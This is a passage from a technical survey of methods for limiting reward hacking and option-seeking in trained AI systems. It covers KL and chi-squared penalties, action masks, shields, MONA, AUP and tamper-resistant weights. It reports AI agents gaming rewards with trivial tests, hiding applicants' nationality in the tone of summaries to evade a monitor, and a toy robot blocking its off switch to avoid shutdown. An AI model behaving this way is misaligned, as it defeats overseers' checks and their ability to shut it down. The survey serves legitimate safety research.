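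$$|p_H - p_{H,0}| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

If the checker accepts 60% of answers at the start, guaranteeing a change of no more than 10 percentage points requires β = 20. The same bound then applies to correct answers, so the model can't improve by more than 10 points.

The bound also doesn't determine whether hacks become more or less common. Suppose two worlds have the same checker and base policy, but the accepted answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, and the penalty depends only on the policy and its base, so training proceeds identically. If training makes hacks rarer in one world, it therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other.

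Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that a method whose only information about correctness comes from the checker cannot *guarantee* fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A particular method may still work on a particular task, and outside knowledge about which answers are correct can rule out one of the two worlds.

The exact best policy under a KL penalty keeps hacks and correct answers to the same prompt in the same proportions as the base policy, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. A real network can drift much further from those proportions, since all its answers depend on the same weights, so an update that favours one hack may favour many others.

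Moya and colleagues show such a drift in a small Qwen2 model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them. They first fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

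They then repeated the training with audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, and used the results to adjust each update. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to raise correctness to 95.2%. The main comparison is between training with and without audits, so it shows the effect of auditing but not how much a KL penalty would have helped.

### Anchoring the states a policy reaches

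*Correlated Proxies* proposes its penalty on visited states for tasks where small changes in behaviour accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of entering a bad state it can't leave. If a new policy doubles this chance to 2%, it diverges from the base by only 0.004 nats at each step in the good state. But over 100 steps, the probability of ending up in the bad state rises from 63% to 87%.

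The paper uses a similar example to prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement over the base policy. A policy may score better on the penalized objective and still be worse by the true standard. Counting the total divergence, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, makes the change more visible, but the total here is still only about 0.17 nats.

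The alternative compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Writing μ₀ for the base policy's occupancy measure, the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it rises slowly when a policy does something very rare under the base. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. In the table of scoring errors, KL divergence falls from 0.082 to 0.0031 nats between the first row and the last, while chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to about ten billion.

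The method comes with a guarantee if the stated reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true one. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measure every improvement over the base in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{stated improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

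For example, if r is 0.8 and the stated improvement and chi-squared divergence are both 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the policy reaches the same stated improvement with a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Designers have to estimate r because they don't have the true reward.

The occupancy measures are also unknown in any large environment. The algorithm therefore trains a second network to distinguish the states and actions of the current policy from those of the base. It uses the network's output to estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ and subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this ratio. It then updates the policy, collects new data and repeats the process.

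The researchers tested the method with five flawed rewards. A traffic controller earned reward for the average speed of all cars, and without a penalty it learned to stop a car on a motorway ramp so that traffic on the main road could flow freely. A pandemic planner's reward left out political costs, and an insulin controller's reward put saving money first. A robot meant to water tomatoes could collect reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked wet. The fifth reward, for a chatbot, came from a small, unreliable scoring model. The table gives median scores by the true standard, where higher is better.

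| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

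Without a penalty, all five policies did much worse than their base. Anchoring states had the clearest advantage in the insulin task, where the KL penalty on actions kept the policy from doing much worse than its base but did not improve on it. In the pandemic task, the planner did far worse under every kind of penalty than it did when trained on the true reward. The tomato robot outscored one trained on the true reward, which suggests that the training on the true reward was imperfect.

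These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they come from the penalty weight that scored best by the true standard, which designers normally can't check. In the traffic task, using a quarter of that weight gave a score of −54,350, almost as bad as having no penalty.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, anchoring states with KL divergence is the same as anchoring actions, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Switching from KL to chi-squared divergence can still help. In comparisons judged by a language model, the median chi-squared policy beat the base 52.8% of the time, against 51.5% for the median KL policy. The larger difference was in reliability. The worst of five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%. The distinction between states and actions should matter more for agents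 that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment also affects what happens next.

Chi-squared divergence would also penalize a sudden switch like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem much more heavily than KL divergence does. Making a one-in-a-billion course of action certain produces a KL divergence of 20.7 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a billion.

In practice, the second network has to learn the ratios from samples, and those samples will almost certainly not include a state that the base policy reaches once in a billion runs. The algorithm also clips the penalty to keep training stable, which limits how strongly it discourages the most extreme departures from the base.

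## Hard constraints and shorter planning horizons

KL penalties and quantilizers make some behaviour less likely, but the system can still do anything the base policy might do. A hard constraint rules out certain actions or states, whatever the objective is. A shorter planning horizon stops rewards for later outcomes from affecting how training adjusts earlier actions.

Suppose a constraint permits only the policies in a set C, and training finds the best of them for an objective θ:

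$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi\in C} J_\theta(\pi).$$

Changing the objective cannot produce a policy outside C. Within C, training is as retargetable as before, and the counting argument applies to the outcomes that the permitted policies can reach. For example, suppose a maximizer can shut down or choose one of nine outcomes that require staying active. If all ten outcomes have different utilities, it stays active under 90% of the possible orderings. Forbidding four of the active outcomes lowers this only to five in six, or about 83%. The constraint has to forbid all nine to make the maximizer shut down under every objective.

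### Masking actions

The simplest hard constraint is an action mask. A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Before this conversion, a mask sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity, so that the action's probability is exactly zero. If a policy would choose three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the mask forbids the most likely one, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

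Masking invalid actions need not slow learning. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Huang and Ontañón that training with masked probabilities still moves the policy in the right direction on average. Without a mask, discouraging an invalid action in the states an agent visits can suppress valid actions in other states, because the change spreads through shared parts of the network.

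Developers can also leave an action available and subtract a penalty for using it. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking for a language model that learns chess, points out that this becomes a hard mask only as the penalty goes to infinity. A finite penalty is a term in the objective, so larger rewards can outweigh it.

### The corridor to the off switch

A small grid shows how a mask can apply under every objective and still fail to block the behaviour that matters. Squares 1 to 3 form a corridor, and the other numbered squares form a room.

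| 1: person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5: crate | 6: robot and workbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | wall | 7: off switch | 8 | 9 |

Square 7 has a switch that turns the robot off for good when anyone steps on it. The person walks one square per step towards the switch and reaches it on step 4. Only the robot can push the crate. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that it ends at the workbench while still on.

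The developers want only people to operate the switch, so they mask the robot's move onto square 7. If the robot stays at its workbench, it earns 3 before the person turns it off. But it can push the crate onto square 4 and return to the workbench on the next step. The person then can't get into the room, and the robot earns 19 without pressing the switch.

Now suppose the developers swap the objective, so that the robot earns 1 for each step it spends turned off and nothing for work.

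| Objective | Best behaviour without the mask | Best behaviour with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step at the workbench | Blocks the entrance, earns 19 | Blocks the entrance, earns 19 |
| 1 per step turned off | Steps on the switch, earns 18 | Lets the person reach the switch, earns 17 |

The robot obeys the mask under both objectives, but the objective still determines whether it accepts or prevents shutdown. The mask restricts actions on the switch but not on the route to it, so it doesn't reduce option-seeking.

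Tests of language-model agents can have a similar gap. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures whether agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *MONA* that the real world usually offers so many ways to do something that it is hard to draw a boundary around the safe ones.

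### Shields built from a model

A shield can cover indirect routes because it checks actions against a formal model of their consequences. According to *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a mask filters the actions before the agent chooses, while a shield monitors the agent's choices and corrects only those that violate a specification.

To build a shield for the grid, the designer writes down a property, such as "the person can always reach the switch", and marks every state that violates it. A program then repeatedly marks states from which the robot cannot avoid a violation, until it finds no more. While the robot is running, the shield rejects any action that leads to a marked state. It therefore stops the robot from pushing the crate onto square 4, whatever its objective. Training can no longer retarget the robot from leaving the entrance open to blocking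 it.

The shield also lowers the robot's best score at the workbench from 19 to 3. The 16 lost points come from work the robot would have done after the person came to turn it off. A better shield couldn't avoid this loss, because the robot can't do that work if it is shut down.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate and complete. If the robot could talk, it might persuade the person that the switch was on another floor. A shield whose model contains only squares and crates would not block that statement.

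Even the physical part of a model can be wrong. Most shields assume that designers know the relevant dynamics, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is rare in practice. Their shield instead uses sets of possible transition probabilities, which a designer can estimate from samples. For instance, the data might show only that a crate slips between 1% and 3% of the time. They prove that the shield admits exactly those policies that are safe for the whole set. It therefore gives up no more performance than the safety requirement demands, given the uncertainty in the model.

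### Capping an expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process puts a limit on a running total instead of on single actions. The designer defines a cost alongside the reward and sets a cap d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. In the grid, let the cost be 1 if the robot blocks the entrance during an episode, and let d be 0.1. The best policy then blocks the entrance in 10% of episodes and earns 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 3, or 4.6 on average.

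If training meets the cap, no objective can raise the rate of blocking above 10%. The cap resembles the quantilizer's ceiling, except that the designer sets it directly and doesn't need a base policy that rarely blocks. But it only limits the average, so the person can still find the entrance blocked in up to one episode out of ten.

Meeting the cap is also hard. The usual method maximizes J_R − λ(J_C − d), raising the multiplier λ while the cost J_C is above the cap d and lowering it while the cost is below. Blocking the entrance gains the robot 16 points, so the best policy always blocks when λ is below 16 and never blocks when λ is above 16. The multiplier can oscillate around 16, making the robot alternate between the two policies. If the developers double the rewards, the critical value becomes 32. A multiplier tuned for one objective therefore doesn't enforce the cap under another,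 and has to adjust again. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists such oscillation among the method's well-known weaknesses, along with enforcing only a soft limit on expected cost.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a simulated car trained with a standard multiplier method had an average cost of 43.0 after two million steps, well above the limit of 25. Adding signals from a vision-language model reduced the cost to 25.6, but 200 evaluation episodes showed no detectable difference in the rate of catastrophes.

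*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, describes a better result from SafeVLA, which applies the same kind of constraint to robot models. SafeVLA reduced the models' cumulative safety costs and maintained their success at tasks.

The method needs extra care with language models. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) adds a cap on harmful responses to GRPO, an algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. If every response in a group earns the same task reward, doubling the multiplier doubles both the differences between their penalties and the standard deviation, so the update stays the same. The automatic harm scorer was also biased, and this bias, rather than the cap, determined whether the multiplier rose or fell. The paper fixed these problems by keeping the multiplier out of the division and calibrating the scorer on a few hundred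 labelled responses. With both changes, 4.8% of responses to held-out prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO.

### What shields and checks have cost

In small simulations, shields often improve performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. With little data, shielded agents in a game about crossing a frozen lake were safe but scored barely above zero. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded agents did about equally well. In a Pac-Man game, the worst 1% of results with a shield were better than the average without one.

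A learned check can have the same effect. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a simulated dark room, the average return was 0.898 with its check and 0.808 without it, and the safety cost was 0.920 with the check and 2.002 without it.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a shield may lower reward where risky behaviour would increase it. It also found that in some environments the agent's reward fell each time the shield changed, then recovered as the agent adapted.

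For language-model agents, the equivalent of a shield is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such checks on a simulated airline help desk, where the booking system would carry out any well-formed request even if company policy forbade it. Each check read the database and allowed the call or rejected it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent could try something else.

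With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, also over 250 runs, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from one check, on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks were not fully hard constraints, because a call went through whenever the checking program crashed.

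The benefit may not be general. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar checks on the same family of tasks and found no significant effect.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) by enforcing rules about the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Their system, Agent-C, translates the rules into logic. While the model is writing a tool call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. If it would, the model has to write a different call. All runs with Agent-C followed the rules, including when a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break them. The table shows results for ordinary customers.

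| Agent and task | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Followed them and finished the task without Agent-C | Followed them and finished the task with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

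In these figures, a task counts as finished only if the agent also followed the rules, so they could hide a loss of capability. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7.0% of ordinary retail runs. Even if it finished the task in all of those runs, its total completion rate would be 83.5%, so Agent-C lowered the rate by at most 3 points. For the airline tasks, the same calculation gives a maximum loss of 28 points. Agent-C also made Qwen3-32B slower, with the average ordinary task taking 480 seconds instead of 333.

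Rules written for one application are likely to reduce capability less than generic ones. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs against five general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment or deletion. The rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, and 79.2% of those in banking, where legitimate tasks often involve moving money. A shield might have interrupted these runs, but some of the agents could have recovered. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment.

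Most of these tests favour constraints because the forbidden actions are also mistakes. For example, an agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket fails its task. In the off-switch grid, however, the forbidden action scores highest, so the constrained agent loses 16 of the 19 points.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Instead of forbidding the push, a developer could train the robot so that it never learns what the push is good for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high rewards later, even many steps later. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to cut this link with myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Training chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

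$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

In the grid, pushing the crate earns nothing on that step, while staying at the workbench earns 1. If the overseer doesn't approve of the push, the robot stays and lets the person turn it off. A longer horizon can change this. A robot that maximizes its reward over the next two steps, replanning at every step, still never pushes. A robot that looks four steps ahead pushes on step 2, because it would get three steps of work after the push but only two before shutdown if it stayed.

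Swapping the rewards of later outcomes doesn't change how MONA trains an earlier action, as long as the overseer's approvals stay the same. The overseer can still retarget the training by changing those approvals. For example, an overseer who approved of blocking the entrance would get a robot that blocks it.

### MONA's three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then code that returned its input unchanged.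 The MONA model earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then used its own summary to decide on the loan. The applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

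The ordinarily trained model exceeded 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions. Training did not encourage it to hide a signal in the summary, because the reward for the loan decision was not used to train the summary.

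In one run, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The ordinarily trained model still avoided mentioning it and kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already so reluctant to mention nationality that it rarely did so during training. If so, the stability came mainly from the base policy rather than the training method. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, by contrast, the same kind of bug had a drastic effect.

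In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for each of two boxes. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized a single step pushed in one box as intended, and agents blocked the camera more often as their horizons grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking the camera. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

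### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer runs a plan and bases approval on the result, because this restores the incentive that MONA removes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of its loan decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

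MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. MONA doesn't guarantee that longer hacks won't occur either, because an agent may stumble on the first part of one that looks good in the short run, or may have learned to hack before this training began. A longer horizon also doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

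How much capability MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as perfect imitation. If the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. A real overseer falls short of this, so the agent misses good plans that the overseer can't recognize. The paper's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until the game was over. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still catch and fix.

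*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, tested a trained model as the overseer. Heath first checked the data DeepMind had released for its neural-network version of the task. Ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera 91.5% of the time, while MONA ended with no blocking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to a hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions.

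The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. It does suggest that the harder part is getting useful work from an agent trained with imperfect approval.

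### Penalizing changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, keeps the long horizon and lets the designer choose any objective. It penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve *other* goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer picks n extra reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still earn under extra reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

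$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The absolute value discourages option-seeking because it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The penalty stays the same when the designer replaces the main objective R. But it is finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

In the off-switch grid, suppose the only extra goal is to spend time on square 9, which earns 1 point per step, and λ is 1. Step 2 is the robot's last chance to block the entrance. It could earn 17 points for the extra goal if it pushes the crate but only 1 if it does nothing, so pushing the crate incurs a penalty of 16. This cancels the 16 points from the extra work, and walking back to the bench adds another point of penalty, so accepting shutdown is better.

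However, a robot that does nothing on step 1 could still push the crate on step 2. It could earn 17 points for the extra goal by waiting and 18 by pushing at once, so the penalty for pushing is only 1. Including the walk back, the manoeuvre incurs a penalty of 2 and gains 16. Comparing the push with one step of doing nothing misses most of the change, because the robot could already block the entrance.

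The first experiments used gridworlds not much bigger than this one. In one, the agent could disable an off switch to finish its task, but with the AUP penalty it left the switch alone. Later in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the method in SafeLife, whose large, randomly generated worlds are based on Conway's Game of Life. Agents there build or remove patterns of cells and can easily damage others nearby. Preserving an agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects while still completing its tasks, with modest overhead. However, the side effects in SafeLife were damaged patterns, and the agents had no shutdown to resist, so these larger tests provide little evidence about option-seeking.

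## Models that resist being retrained

Penalties, masks and shields are part of a particular training run or the software around a model, so anyone who later trains the same weights without them is again using an ordinary retargetable procedure. For a KL penalty, this follows from the exp(R/β) ceiling, which grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the protection can disappear quickly. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A KL penalty can limit this. However, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad misalignment returned after minimal further training without the penalty.

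Soligo and colleagues explain this by arguing that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in only one domain, and is more stable. The penalty keeps training away from this easy solution but doesn't make it harder to reach afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a different solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly reduced broad misalignment while fitting the data equally well.

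The speed of such reversals is hard to determine. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length between the datasets mostly explained why a few examples of good behavior seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly switch the same models between misaligned and aligned.

More lasting stability would have to come from the weights themselves. A released model's weights resist retraining for k steps if the behaviour that matters stays the same after someone else trains the model for k steps on any objective they choose. No weights can resist for every k, because someone with enough computing power could discard them and train a new model from scratch. Researchers therefore measure resistance by how many steps or tokens of training it takes to change the behaviour.

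### Training against simulated retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR for models that anyone can download and fine-tune. The developers first suppress some hazardous knowledge by an ordinary method. They then repeat the following steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
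2. Measure how confidently the copy now predicts hazardous text.
3. Change the original model's weights in the direction that would make the copy less certain.
4. In the same update, keep the original's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights w that minimize

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w),$$

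where attack(w) is the fine-tuned copy, L_TR is low when that copy is uncertain about hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the original still handles harmless text well. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the change that fine-tuning makes as a fixed amount added to the weights.

The choice of L_TR strongly affected how long the resistance lasted. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained for large prediction errors instead of uncertainty, the copy's error rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning but soon fell back. Training for uncertainty eventually held the copy back over all 64 steps.

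The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, excluding the subjects related to the hazard. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic.

| Hazardous subject | General knowledge, before and after TAR | Hazardous knowledge, before and after TAR | The same after later fine-tuning, with TAR | After later fine-tuning, with RMU |
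|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% → 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% → 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% → 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

The last two columns average over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, each lasting 500 steps by default. TAR kept most of its effect, while RMU lost nearly all of its effect, though TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that differed from the simulated kind. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting the weights with noise could provide strong resistance but would make the model useless.

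Independent tests have been less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind led to highly harmful answers while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The published TAR model did somewhat better than an undefended one in the worst case, but before any tampering it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of this 27-point drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped a little with one and had no effect on the other two.

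Defences did better against mild retraining. In a test with few steps and mostly harmless data, tuning the settings of a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. This could help developers who erode a safeguard by accident, but it does little to stop someone determined to remove it.

### Leaving knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed hazardous material from the pretraining data. A program searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document with two or more such terms, 8.42% of the total. In a looser version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion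 tokens, with and without filtering.

After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, the filtered models still knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful topics. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

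Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not very much. They expect getting good data to be the harder part of retraining, since the fairly harmless research dataset they used as a stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make, along with its companion datasets and tests. They also tried teaching the model false information about the subject, but this added no clear protection beyond filtering.

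*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical tokens as well as whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token-level filtering as after RMU. This advantage grew with model size, but larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute under every method.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column is DETER's figure divided by the size of the pretraining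 data, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model parameters | Filtering alone | Token-level filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER | DETER, as a share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
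| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

For the largest model, DETER required 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone. The damage to other abilities was small. The model's prediction loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone made it 0.02 lower. The damage to biology was greater because biology overlaps with medicine.

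Glarou and Jaggi emphasize that the advantage over filtering grows with model size. But the last column shows no such growth relative to the amount of pretraining, though the largest model also had weaker suppression. Every model in the experiment eventually caught up with the unfiltered one, and Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts of retraining as small in absolute terms.

Filtering alone looks far weaker in this table than in the experiment with biological threats, where it withstood 300 million tokens, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions.

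### Missing knowledge and fixed aims

Most of these methods make certain outcomes hard to reach, but they don't lock in what the model aims at. A model that knows nothing about pathogens is like DQN in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the reward won't quickly lead it to an outcome that requires the missing knowledge, but training can still redirect it among the things it knows how to do. For instance, someone could train it to resist shutdown, because this mainly takes general skills such as planning and persuasion. Filtering out those skills would also remove most of the model's usefulness.

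O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities. Other researchers had filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour with adversarial prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one such family of models, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

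Tamirisa and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. TAR was much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preserving a disposition. They also used TAR to protect a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but after later fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% without TAR. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

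### The pull of pretraining

Some dispositions persist without any special training, but they are often the ones developers were trying to change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

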